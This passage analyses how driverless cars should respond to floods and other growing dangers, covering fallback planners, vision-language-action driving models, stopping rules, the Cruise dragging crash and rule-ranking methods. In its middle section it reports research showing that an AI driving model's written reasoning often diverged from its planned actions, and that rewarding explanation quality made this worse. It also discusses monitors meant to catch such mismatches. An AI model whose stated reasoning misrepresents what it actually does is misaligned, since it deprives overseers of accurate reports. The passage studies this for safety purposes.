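The simulated flights allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. On the drone's own computer, the object detector and a small embedding model together took about 0.05 seconds. Over the network, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. Newer models may be faster. A car at 25 mph travels about 210 metres in 18.9 seconds, so it would have to slow almost to a stop, or stop completely, while it waited. If the car were already standing in water rising 5 cm a minute, the water would rise about 1.6 cm in that time.

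### Preparing the slow answers in advance

Ganai and colleagues' system, FORTRESS, avoids most of the delay by running the slow models before anything goes wrong. It starts with general kinds of places to escape to, such as "vacant road shoulders" for a car. During normal operation, a vision-language model looks for places that fit, and the system stores their coordinates. A language model also lists possible nearby hazards, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

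The system turns each of these failure modes into a fast test. Let d(x, φ) be the distance between the embedding of whatever lies near a point x and the embedding of failure mode φ, and let Δ<sub>φ</sub> be a distance that nearly all known safe descriptions exceed. The danger at x is then

θ<sub>φ</sub>(x) = Δ<sub>φ</sub> − d(x, φ)

A positive value marks the point as unsafe. When an alarm sounds, a planner searches for a path that avoids all the unsafe points and leads to one of the stored places. If it finds none, it tries another place.

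On the drone, the slower steps ran in advance. Finding possible landing places took 5.8 seconds, and listing failure modes took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. After the alarm, the safety test took 0.011 seconds and path planning took 1.28 seconds. In simulation, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a rooftop more than 90% of the time. It failed when every roof had something unsafe on it.

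The accuracy of the safety test depended heavily on the embedding model. OpenAI's model scored 0.90 on written road scenes (the average of its accuracy on safe scenes and its accuracy on unsafe ones). On data from the walking robot, it scored 0.66, while a model called Qwen2 scored 0.90. A third model was best for boats. The best model in one setting may not be the best in another, so a company would need flood examples to find out which one works best for floods.

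FORTRESS also treats hazards as circles of fixed size around objects and uses fixed places as goals. Ganai and colleagues list both as limitations. Because floodwater spreads, the system would have to keep redrawing the unsafe area and checking that its stored goals were still dry. FORTRESS also depends on a separate monitor to detect danger, so if the monitor misclassifies the flood as wet asphalt, the car will not use its prepared escapes.

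### Driving models that reason in words

A vision-language-action model combines perception, reasoning and planning in one system. It turns camera images and text into driving actions, often with written reasoning. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of these models, Alpamayo, for other companies to build on. NVIDIA described the first reasoning version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025).

The model receives recent video, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a route instruction. *Training Cars to Reason*, a summary of the work, describes the video input as two seconds from each of four cameras. The model first writes a short explanation of a driving decision and its cause, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers. It then outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds, as 64 points a tenth of a second apart.

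A separate network, the action expert, produces the path. It starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into values for acceleration and for how sharply the car turns. Each step has the form

a<sub>t+δ</sub> = a<sub>t</sub> + δ v(a<sub>t</sub>, o, Reason)

where a is the whole list of values, δ is 0.1, o stands for the images and motion, Reason is the written explanation and v is the correction that the network has learned to make.

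In road tests, NVIDIA measured a total delay of 99 milliseconds, in which time a car at 40 mph travels about 1.8 metres. *Training Cars to Reason* names the hardware as an RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a powerful workstation processor. So the gap that Yu and colleagues describe between slow reasoning and fast control has narrowed, at least for an explanation of a sentence or two. Longer explanations increase the delay because the model produces text piece by piece. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck, followed by path generation.

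To measure the benefit of reasoning, NVIDIA trained one version to output only a path and another to write an explanation first. Each produced six paths, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's path. On difficult cases, reasoning cut the average error over six seconds from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 12%. On more ordinary cases, it cut the error from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, or about 5%.

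That gain is real and, as NVIDIA had hoped, larger where driving is harder. But it is only 13 cm, and a car has to choose one path without knowing which of the six is best. In another test, the single most likely path was about two metres off on average. In simulation, reasoning reduced the share of runs in which the car left the drivable area from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell only from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. NVIDIA chose those simulated scenes for their dense traffic, so they are weak evidence of how the car would handle floodwater.

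Newer versions are larger. NVIDIA released the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 in March (NVIDIA, 2026) and announced the 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super in June (NVIDIA, 2026). According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the latest model also accepts images from all around the car. A robotaxi reversing up the slope out of the flooded dip must see whether other cars are coming down behind it, and the tests of Alpamayo-R1 used only two front-facing cameras.

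### Does the written reasoning control the car?

An explanation such as "stop because the water may be deep" is useful only if the car then stops. In Alpamayo, the explanation can influence the car's path but doesn't have to. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert, which plans the path, draws on everything the language model has processed, including the images, the car's motion and the explanation. It could therefore learn to plan mostly from the images and ignore the explanation.

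NVIDIA measured how often the model's explanation matched the path it planned for the car. Software converted each path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the decision in the explanation. After the initial training on written examples, the consistency score was 0.62 out of 1. The researchers then rewarded the model for good explanations, as graded by another AI model. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53, so the explanations had become a less accurate guide to what the car would do.

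When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency, the score rose sharply to 0.85, which still leaves a mismatch in roughly one case in seven. The higher score also doesn't prove that the words control the path, because the model could derive both from the same images. For example, a car that writes "stop for the red light" and stops might have stopped without writing anything.

A more direct test is to change the words and leave the images alone. *VLADriveBench* (2026) does this by replacing Alpamayo's explanation with other text before the action expert runs. As a check, the researchers put the model's own explanation back in and got exactly the same path, so any change after a swap must come from the new words. If replacing "continue, the road is only wet" with "stop, the water is deep" left the path unchanged, the explanation would be only commentary. If the path changed, a wrong explanation could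 cause a wrong action, so its accuracy would matter more.

A second program could also compare the explanation with the path while the car is driving, and stop the car or ask for help if they conflict. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests such monitors on 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. The pairs include no examples of pulling over, leaving the lane slightly to get round something, or abandoning a sideways manoeuvre, because Alpamayo rarely or never writes explanations of those kinds. A car facing floodwater may well need to pull over or abandon a sideways manoeuvre, and the monitors have not been tested on either.

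Even a consistent model may propose an action the car cannot carry out. Yu and colleagues give the example of reversing on a narrow road, which is safe only if there is enough room behind. In the dip, the car should reverse to dry ground only if the lane behind is clear and the tyres still grip, and other parts of the ADS have to check both.

### Can reasoning replace experience?

Yu and colleagues argue that the key to handling rare events is better reasoning, not more data. They say a system that only matches patterns fails when no pattern fits. NVIDIA said similarly, when it launched Alpamayo, that models need to reason about cause and effect in situations outside their training.

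A language model could plausibly help a driverless car respond to a flood. Its training text includes a lot about floods, including advice not to drive into water of unknown depth, and it could apply that advice on a street where no robotaxi has encountered flooding before. It could also interpret other drivers' behaviour. Yu and colleagues suggest that a car should infer trouble ahead when it meets a vehicle coming the wrong way. Cars backing out of an underpass in a storm would support the same inference.

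But the Alpamayo results don't clearly separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of extra data. NVIDIA had about 80,000 hours of driving, and used 700,000 video segments with written explanations to teach the model to reason. The version that reasoned had learned from information the other version lacked. The comparison shows that explanations are useful training data, but not that reasoning can make up for a lack of examples. *Alpamayo-R1* warns that a model trained to imitate explanations may memorise common patterns of reasoning and fail in new situations.

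The San Antonio car also did not need reasoning, since a simple rule to stop would have been enough. Reasoning helps most when the car must infer the danger from several clues, or when its engineers never thought of it.

Ambiguous images are a more serious problem, because sound reasoning from a wrong description leads to a wrong action. One of NVIDIA's examples shows a construction site on a rainy day. Before the reward training, the model's description was "The road is wet, and the traffic is moving smoothly." This may have been true, but it left out the barriers, the one thing the car had to react to. After the training, the description included the barriers and the model steered round them.

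Even with general knowledge of floods, a car must still estimate how deep the water in front of it is, and vision-language models can make large errors when they estimate depth from photographs. A car whose model correctly classifies 40 cm of water as dangerous may still drive into water that deep because the model has estimated the depth at 15 cm.

The car can allow for this if it keeps track of how unsure it is. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, h the harm of driving into deep water and c the cost of stopping needlessly. Driving on has an expected cost of ph, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, so stopping is better when

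p > c / (c + h)

If driving into deep water is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, and stopping short of the water is safe, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above about 0.5%. The car can't apply this rule if its model outputs only the most likely description, which may be "wet road" even when there is a 5% chance of deep water.

Alpamayo can produce several explanations and paths for the same scene, and disagreement among them could serve as a warning, though it could often miss deep water. If each explanation had an independent 5% chance of mentioning deep water, all six in a set of six would omit it about 74% of the time. It would be better to have the model estimate the probability of deep water directly, and to check its estimates against measured floods. Yu and colleagues advise checking a model's output against sensor data and maps, and the car could also compare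 the estimate with a depth calculated from a map of the dry road.

A model that processes two seconds of video will also miss rising water. At 5 cm a minute, the water rises less than 2 mm in those two seconds and about 5 mm over the 6.4 seconds of the planned path. The model could correctly classify each moment as "stopped behind a stationary car in shallow water" until the water was no longer shallow. To detect the rise, the ADS would have to store its estimates of the waterline and compare them over several minutes.

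## When stopping is the wrong response

A driverless car that meets something it can't handle usually stops, and in most cases it should. A 2,000 kg car at 40 mph has about 320 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and stopping brings that to zero. Once stationary, the car can't injure anyone by its own movement, and its software doesn't have to understand the scene to keep it still. Stopping also gives a remote assistant time to look around.

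The right kind of stop depends on the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British vocabulary of automated driving, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately.

In both examples the fault is in the vehicle, and the surroundings will probably be no more dangerous in ten minutes. But a robotaxi that has stopped in a flooded dip may be in more danger the longer it stays. The San Antonio car would have been safe if it had stopped before it reached the water.

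### What the rules require of a stopping place

Under the SAE standard J3016, the form of the minimal risk condition can vary with the failure, the operational design domain and the conditions at the time. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) warns that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name, and that J3016 disclaims coverage of safety. The standard calls the stopped state "stable", but this describes the car when it stops and does not require the place to stay safe afterwards.

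The Stanford Center for Internet and Society commentary also notes that if an MRC is whatever stopped state a particular ADS can reach, every ADS that can stop at all will always reach one. It proposes two terms to avoid this problem. The attainable MRC is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its ADS. The expected MRC is the state the car should reach given the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not those of the ADS.

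If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors a car needs to check its path to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But the expected minimal risk condition (MRC) is still the shoulder, so the automated driving system has failed. If a blizzard blocks the road for every vehicle, stopping in the lane is both the best the car can do and the expected MRC. In the flooded dip, the expected MRC is arguably the dry ground at the top of the slope, provided the lane behind is clear. A robotaxi that stays at the bottom because its software can't reverse that far has failed in the same way as the car that hit the deer.

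The commentary also proposes ranking stopping places from worst to best, starting with an active traffic lane, then shoulders and car parks, and ending with the front of a hospital emergency department. A fixed ranking would not be enough in a flood. The robotaxi in Atlanta, for example, got stuck when it pulled over into a flooded church car park.

The California DMV used to define an MRC as "a low-risk operating condition", which would exclude a car filling with water. New rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), replaced this with the narrower current wording, which mentions only the risk of a crash. The British definition was broader in its March 2022 version, which covered other harm as well as collisions.

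California's deployment rules are more specific about where a car should stop. A manufacturer must describe how its car can come to a controlled stop after a failure that would endanger people. This includes how the car would move a safe distance from active lanes, as far as practicable, and which systems would keep it going until it reaches a place where it can stop. The California DMV also requires a plan for what staff will do once a car reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC). These provisions do not require the stopping place to remain safe, although a good plan could include checking that it does.

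The state also uses the term "vehicle immobilization" for when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. Manufacturers have to report these events when they apply to deploy. A car stranded in a flooded car park would not count, because it is not in a traffic lane.

Under the California DMV's testing rules, emergency officials can send a company a message marking an area to leave or avoid, and the company must pass that direction to its fleet within two minutes. This is the closest the state's rules come to requiring driverless cars to leave an area. It could clear robotaxis from a flooding district, but only after an official learns of the flood, and only if the cars can still get out.

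The United Nations rules are broader. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for two parallel texts: a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation that other countries can write into their own law. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells services to carmakers, says an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver in the conditions it is designed for. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and monitor how it performs on the road.

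A competent driver would not sit in rising water when there was a clear way out, so the general standard could cover the problem. But according to the session notes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the text relies more on safety management, monitoring and each manufacturer's own safety argument than on pass-or-fail tests. SAE's comment that the text does not define an unsafe stopping place is therefore important, because without a definition a manufacturer could show that its cars reliably stop without considering whether the place might later become dangerous.

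Countries could still close this gap. They plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United States does not have to adopt the amended rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating the rules, but can give written notice if it decides it cannot.

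### Dangers that grow while the car stands still

Stopping and waiting is safe only if the danger does not grow while the car is standing still. Let g(t) be the danger to the passenger per minute after the car has been stopped for t minutes. If the danger is small, the total over a wait of T minutes is roughly

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> g(t) dt

On a wide shoulder, the risk per minute, g, is small and roughly constant. If g were one in a million, a 54-minute wait for roadside help would add a risk of about 1 in 18,500. Few passengers would mind that risk, and no manoeuvre in traffic is likely to be much safer.

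A stopped car does not stay safe in rising water. The danger may be close to zero while the water is below the car's floor, then increase steeply once the car begins to lift. A system that measured only the current danger would rate the stop as safe until shortly before it became very unsafe.

Fire can grow even faster than floodwater. If the battery catches fire, the car should stop so the passenger can get out, but it should keep treating the situation as an emergency. Where it stops also matters, since a burning car in a tunnel endangers many more people than one in an empty car park. If the fire is outside the car, such as a wildfire approaching the road, a stopped car may lose its only way out.

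A car that stops on a rail crossing may be hit even if an approaching train brakes as soon as the warning lights start. Suppose the lights start 20 seconds before a 60 mph train would arrive, and the train immediately brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. It would need about 720 metres to stop but would have only about 540, so it would hit the car at about 30 mph. Spending two minutes consulting a remote assistant could therefore be fatal. If the road ahead were clear, the car could instead accelerate gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and clear ten metres of track in under five seconds.

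The assumption also fails when people block a robotaxi to harass the passenger. The car stops because it must not run anyone over, and the people in front of it can then keep it there as long as they like. They may shout at first, then try the doors or break a window. But driving forward could kill someone. If the road behind is clear, the car could back away slowly. Otherwise the best response may still be to stay put with the doors locked and call the police. A growing danger is therefore a reason to consider moving, but moving is not always better.

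### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A robotaxi in San Francisco failed in the opposite way, by moving when it should have stayed still. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, later commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Koopman combined their timelines of the crash.

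About two seconds after the light changed, and about eight seconds before the robotaxi hit anyone, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would be out of the way, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed its lane. Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with California's requirement that drivers slow down or otherwise take care when someone is in a crosswalk.

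The woman got out of the robotaxi's lane but had to stop in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic. By then, the robotaxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver fled. The robotaxi's camera captured the impact, but the software soon lost track of her, detecting her only briefly after that.

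The pedestrian came into the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet in front of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided her. The car sent the command to brake and steer about half a second later because its software had detected something occupying the road, though it was not tracking a pedestrian. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped with her underneath.

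The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the left side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

Her body resisted the car's movement and made the front wheel spin. The software detected the wheelspin but not its cause, and the car gradually slowed, stopping 8.8 seconds after hitting her. If the software had not detected the wheelspin, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

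Exponent blamed three errors for the car's second movement, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and got the car's own location wrong. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, so the parts worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation.

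Cruise's remote assistance contractors connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see from a video clip that it had hit someone, but by then the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging entirely. Nobody was in the car, and blocking a lane for another minute would have been a minor nuisance by comparison.

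The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, but staff did not mention it in their first briefings with regulators. They meant to play the full video and let officials ask questions, but internet problems probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly. The lawyers could not determine which video the DMV saw, and did not interview the regulators. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars.

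Officials needed to know about the car's second movement to judge whether Cruise's fallback was safe. The UN rules could leave a similar reporting gap. According to SAE's comment in GlobalAutoRegs, the text does not require a report when conflicts occur on the way but the car still reaches its stopped state.

### Calculating whether to stay or move

The Cruise car moved when waiting would have cost almost nothing, whereas a passenger in a flooded car may die because the car waits. To compare the two risks, let τ be the time until the water reaches the critical depth, which is the first part of the time-budget formula. Suppose help takes a minutes to arrive on average and is equally likely to arrive in any minute, if it hasn't already. The chance that the water gets there first is then

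P = e<sup>−τ/a</sup>

Let s be the chance that someone suffers death or serious injury if the passenger is still in the car at the critical depth. Staying then has a risk of Ps. Moving has a chance c of seriously injuring someone, inside or outside the car, and a chance f of leaving the car stuck in the same danger as before. Its total risk is c + fPs, which is lower than the risk of staying when

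P > c / [s(1 − f)]

In the flooded dip, let the water again be 0.15 metres deep and the critical depth 0.4 metres. Suppose that help takes 30 minutes on average and that s is 5%. That figure is fairly low because many passengers could still get out at that depth. The other assumptions are:

- **Reversing along the route just driven:** a 0.4% chance of seriously injuring someone and a 10% chance of getting stuck at the present depth.
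- **Going forward:** the same chance of injury, but a 50% chance of getting stuck in deeper water, 0.3 metres deep, while trying to pass the stalled car.
- **Sending the passenger out on foot:** a 0.2% chance of serious injury, plus 0.1 percentage points for each centimetre per minute of rise, because fast-rising water often brings a current.

The table gives the expected number of deaths or serious injuries per 10,000 passengers in this position. None of the figures comes from crash data.

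| Water rises by | Stay and wait | Reverse | Go forward | Leave on foot | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 cm a minute | 18 | 42 | 106 | 23 | Stay |
| 1 cm a minute | 217 | 62 | 219 | 30 | On foot |
| 2.5 cm a minute | 358 | 76 | 259 | 45 | On foot |
| 5 cm a minute | 423 | 82 | 274 | 70 | On foot |
| 10 cm a minute | 460 | 86 | 282 | 120 | Reverse |

At 0.25 cm a minute, the water takes 100 minutes to reach the critical depth, and help will almost certainly come first. Staying is best until the rate reaches about 0.27 cm a minute, and leaving on foot is then best up to about 6.4 cm a minute. Above that, reversing is better because a passenger on foot would have to wade through fast-rising water. Going forward is never the best choice.

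Over most of this range, the ADS should tell the passenger to get out, point out the dry side and unlock the door, rather than drive anywhere. J3016 and California define an MRC only as a state of the vehicle, so an engineer who designs the fallback to meet that definition could easily leave these steps out.

Some passengers can't leave on foot. If the car can only stay or reverse, reversing becomes better when the chance that help will come too late exceeds about 9%. In the example, the chance reaches that level when the water rises at about 0.34 cm a minute. A passenger who uses a walking frame may therefore need the car to move in a flood that another passenger could walk out of.

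The answer also depends heavily on how soon help arrives. If neighbours or a nearby fire crew typically reach the car within five minutes instead of 30, staying is the best choice unless the water is rising faster than about 2 cm a minute. An operator that knows its response times could use them in the calculation, but those times will get longer during a citywide flood, so an average from ordinary breakdowns would make staying look safer than it is.

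Besides reversing immediately or staying for good, the car could wait for a while, measure how fast the water is rising, and reverse only if help has not come. At 1 cm a minute, waiting ten minutes before reversing would reduce the expected harm from 62 to about 50 per 10,000, because help would arrive during the wait in 28% of cases. But by then the water would be 0.25 metres deep. If that doubled the chance of getting stuck to 20%, the expected harm would be 72 per 10,000, and reversing immediately would have been better.

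Adding up injuries in this way treats the passenger and people outside the car equally. Some people would object that a pedestrian behind the car never agreed to take a risk for the passenger's sake. If the operator gave double weight to all harm from the manoeuvre, reversing would be justified only when the chance of help coming too late exceeded about 18%. The car would then wait in some slow floods, but in the example it would still reverse if the water was rising at 1 cm a minute and the passenger couldn't walk.

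### Why many cars should still stop by default

The strongest reason to stop by default is that the ADS may be wrong about what is happening. The calculation assumes that reversing has a 0.4% chance of seriously injuring someone. If the rear sensors are covered in mud or the software has lost track of a person behind the car, the chance could be far higher. At 4%, reversing would be safer than staying only if the water were rising faster than about 7 cm a minute, and even then anyone able to leave on foot would be much safer doing so.

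An unfamiliar scene makes such mistakes more likely. An ADS that has just failed to recognise a flood may also misjudge whether the lane behind is clear. The Cruise crash shows that a car can do serious harm after its software has misread a scene, even at 7.7 mph. Moving slowly gives people more time to get out of the way, but it would not have helped the woman in that crash, who was already under the car.

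False alarms strengthen the case for stopping. When water rises 10 cm a minute, reversing instead of staying prevents about 374 deaths or serious injuries per 10,000 real floods, but each needless reversal still carries the 0.4% risk. If a car reversed needlessly more than about nine times for every real flood of this kind, the policy would injure more people than it saved. Stopping for the same false alarms would cause delays and perhaps some rear-end collisions, but would avoid the risk of reversing into someone.

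Stopping is also easier to test than reversing out of a flood. For stopping, engineers mainly have to test the car's brakes, its grip and the risk from traffic behind. For reversing, they also have to test whether the car can detect people behind it, follow the lane backwards, notice that the water behind has deepened, find dry ground and recognise that it has hit something. Each of those five abilities can work or fail, which already gives 32 combinations, and engineers would have to repeat many of the tests in darkness, heavy rain and different depths of water. A simple fallback that works in nearly every emergency may be safer overall than a more capable one that nobody can test properly.

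But stopping can also harm people, and an operator should count that harm even though the car was stationary. A stopped car can block other people's way out, as the one on Oak Street in San Francisco did. Its passengers can also drown, and their deaths matter as much as the death of a pedestrian hit by a moving car.

The two kinds of failure call for different exceptions to the same default. After any possible collision with a person, the car should stay where it is until a human has checked around and under it, unless staying creates a serious and growing danger. The Cruise car's software detected an impact, which was enough evidence to apply this rule, even though it misidentified the kind of impact.

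When water is rising around a car that has not hit anything, the ADS should warn the passenger at once and keep a way out open. It should reverse only if the water is confirmed, the passenger can't leave safely on foot and the sensors show a clear lane behind. The route just driven is the best candidate because the car recently recorded its slope, width and water depth. But those measurements may be several minutes old, and the water may have risen since.

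## Which rules a car may break to protect a person

Reversing out of the flooded dip may save the passenger, but it may also break traffic law. Most ways out of rising water involve something the same car should refuse to do on an ordinary day:

- **Crossing a solid line** to get round a stalled car. The line protects oncoming drivers, so the car has to check that the other lane will stay empty for long enough.
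- **Mounting a kerb** to reach higher ground. Pedestrians may be standing there for the same reason.
- **Reversing against traffic.** Drivers coming down the slope will not expect it, especially in heavy rain.
- **Passing a closure.** Driving in past a flood barrier is nearly always wrong. But if officials close the road after the car has entered, the car may have to pass the barrier to get out.

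Britain's Highway Code lets human drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. It also forbids reversing further than necessary, so a driver escaping floodwater could reverse as far as dry ground. California's original deployment rules, adopted in 2018, required driverless cars to follow traffic law except where breaking it was necessary for the safety of occupants or other road users. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires only that the risk of traffic infractions be acceptably low.

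The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, also includes a general defence of necessity. A person may break a law to avoid a greater harm, but someone whose negligence created the emergency can still be guilty of an offence based on negligence. An operator that sent a car down a street it should have closed might therefore have a weaker defence. Someone who acts reasonably in an emergency may still have to pay for property they damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case from 1910, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock through a storm. The court accepted that this was prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi could drive through a garden fence to escape a flood, and the operator would pay for the fence.

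So the law would probably excuse a well-judged decision to break a rule in order to escape danger. The harder problem is writing software that breaks a rule when it should and otherwise follows it.

### Fixed rules, weights and ranks

A fixed rule, such as "never cross a solid line", is easy to test. But two fixed rules can conflict and leave no permitted action, and the car will then probably stay where it is. Engineers can add exceptions, but only for conflicts they have thought of.

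With weighted costs, the planner scores how badly each possible path x breaks each rule, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

J(x) = w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>(x) + w<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + w<sub>n</sub>r<sub>n</sub>(x)

It then takes the path with the lowest total. This always gives an answer, but enough small violations can outweigh a serious one.

Ranked rules prevent that. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method behind the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, the company where they worked. Each rule again gives every possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance. A speed limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so only briefly. A rulebook puts the rules in order of priority, and outcome x is at least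 as good as outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

An outcome that does worse than another on one rule can rank above it only if it does better on a more important rule. When the rules form a single list, the car compares outcomes on the top rule and moves down the list only to break ties. The rules don't exclude any outcome entirely, so the car still picks the least bad one when every choice breaks a rule. For example, a car going too fast to stop for an obstacle crosses a double solid line, because avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the lane.

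Two of the paper's other examples would work badly in a flood. One measures harm as the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a passenger drowning in a stationary car would count as zero harm. Another puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ahead of avoiding collisions that someone else causes, so the car hits an obstacle in its lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That is reasonable, but in a flood, a crash while reversing up a lane would usually be the operator's fault, whereas people might blame a drowning on the weather. An operator that ranked rules by fault could therefore protect itself instead of the passenger. Floods are a good argument for having national regulation set the priorities after public discussion, which Censi and colleagues consider ideal.

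### A ranked list for the flooded dip

Suppose the passenger in the dip can't wade out and the water is rising by 5 cm a minute. Dry ground is 40 metres back up the lane, and passing the stalled car means driving 15 metres over a solid line. The injury figures below come from the stay-or-move calculation, with the same invented inputs.

| Rule, most important first | Stay | Reverse | Go forward |
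|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries per 10,000 cases | 423 | 82 | 274 |
| Metres reversed against traffic | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Metres driven over a solid line | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The car reverses because reversing has the lowest score on the top rule. If the water were rising by only 0.25 cm a minute, staying would have the lowest injury score, so the car would stay where it was with the same list. If the engineers had put the two traffic rules first, the car would stay however fast the water rose.

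Weighted penalties can give the same answer here. Suppose each unit of injury adds one point, each metre of reversing five and each metre over the line three, and the car picks the option with the lowest total. Staying then scores 423 points, reversing 282 and going forward 319. But if dry ground were 80 metres behind the car instead of 40, and the risks were unchanged, reversing would score 482. The car would go forward into deeper water, at more than three times the risk of reversing, because it had farther to reverse. A higher weight on injury would fix this case, but the engineers would need one set of weights that worked in every case.

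Ranking has the opposite weakness, because a tiny difference on the top rule decides everything. If staying had an injury score of 62 and reversing 61, the car would reverse 40 metres against traffic for a gain much smaller than the error in either score. The engineers could round injury scores to the nearest ten, which would make these two equal, but 64.9 and 65.1 would still round to different values. Treating any two scores within ten of each other as equal can leave the car with no best option. Suppose reversing scored 50, going forward 57 and staying 64. The traffic rules would make the car choose going forward over reversing and staying over going forward, but the injury scores would make it choose reversing over staying.

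The top rule in the table counts harm to the passenger and to people outside the car together. In 2017, a German government ethics commission on automated driving put human life above property and animals. It accepted programming that reduces the number of injuries, but rejected choosing victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. It also held that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't.

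If that last principle is read as strictly ranking bystanders above passengers, it would forbid reversing in almost any flood, since reversing nearly always adds some risk for people behind the car and staying adds none. It seems more sensible to forbid the car from driving at a person it has detected, but let it take a small risk of hitting someone it hasn't. Harm to bystanders and harm to passengers would then rank equally. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to combine equally ranked rules in a weighted sum, so harm to a bystander could still count twice as much as harm to a passenger.

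They also prove that adding a rule at the bottom of such a list only settles ties and leaves all existing preferences as they were, but adding it higher up can change decisions that have nothing to do with the hazard it addresses. A rule against deep water would be useless at the bottom, so the engineers would have to insert it near the top and then recheck how the car behaves in every other situation.

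### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have shown that pursuing one sensible aim can mean failing at another. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features meant to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the problem until a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they were impeding it or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

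The recall covered 3,067 systems. Waymo linked the behaviour to no collisions and 12 police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, the fleet was covering about two million miles a week that autumn, so the cars received about one such citation per 1.2 million miles.

Waymo has not published how it coded the two aims of waiting for a school bus and keeping out of the way. If waiting had ranked strictly above keeping out of the way, the car would have stayed put even if it misjudged who was impeding whom. The fix, which Waymo finished installing on 17 November 2025, in effect adopts this ranking, so the software no longer puts clearing the way ahead of waiting for the bus.

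But the cars kept passing buses. In a letter quoted by The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes in the 2025–26 school year, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. One car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. NHTSA opened a formal review of the recall on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

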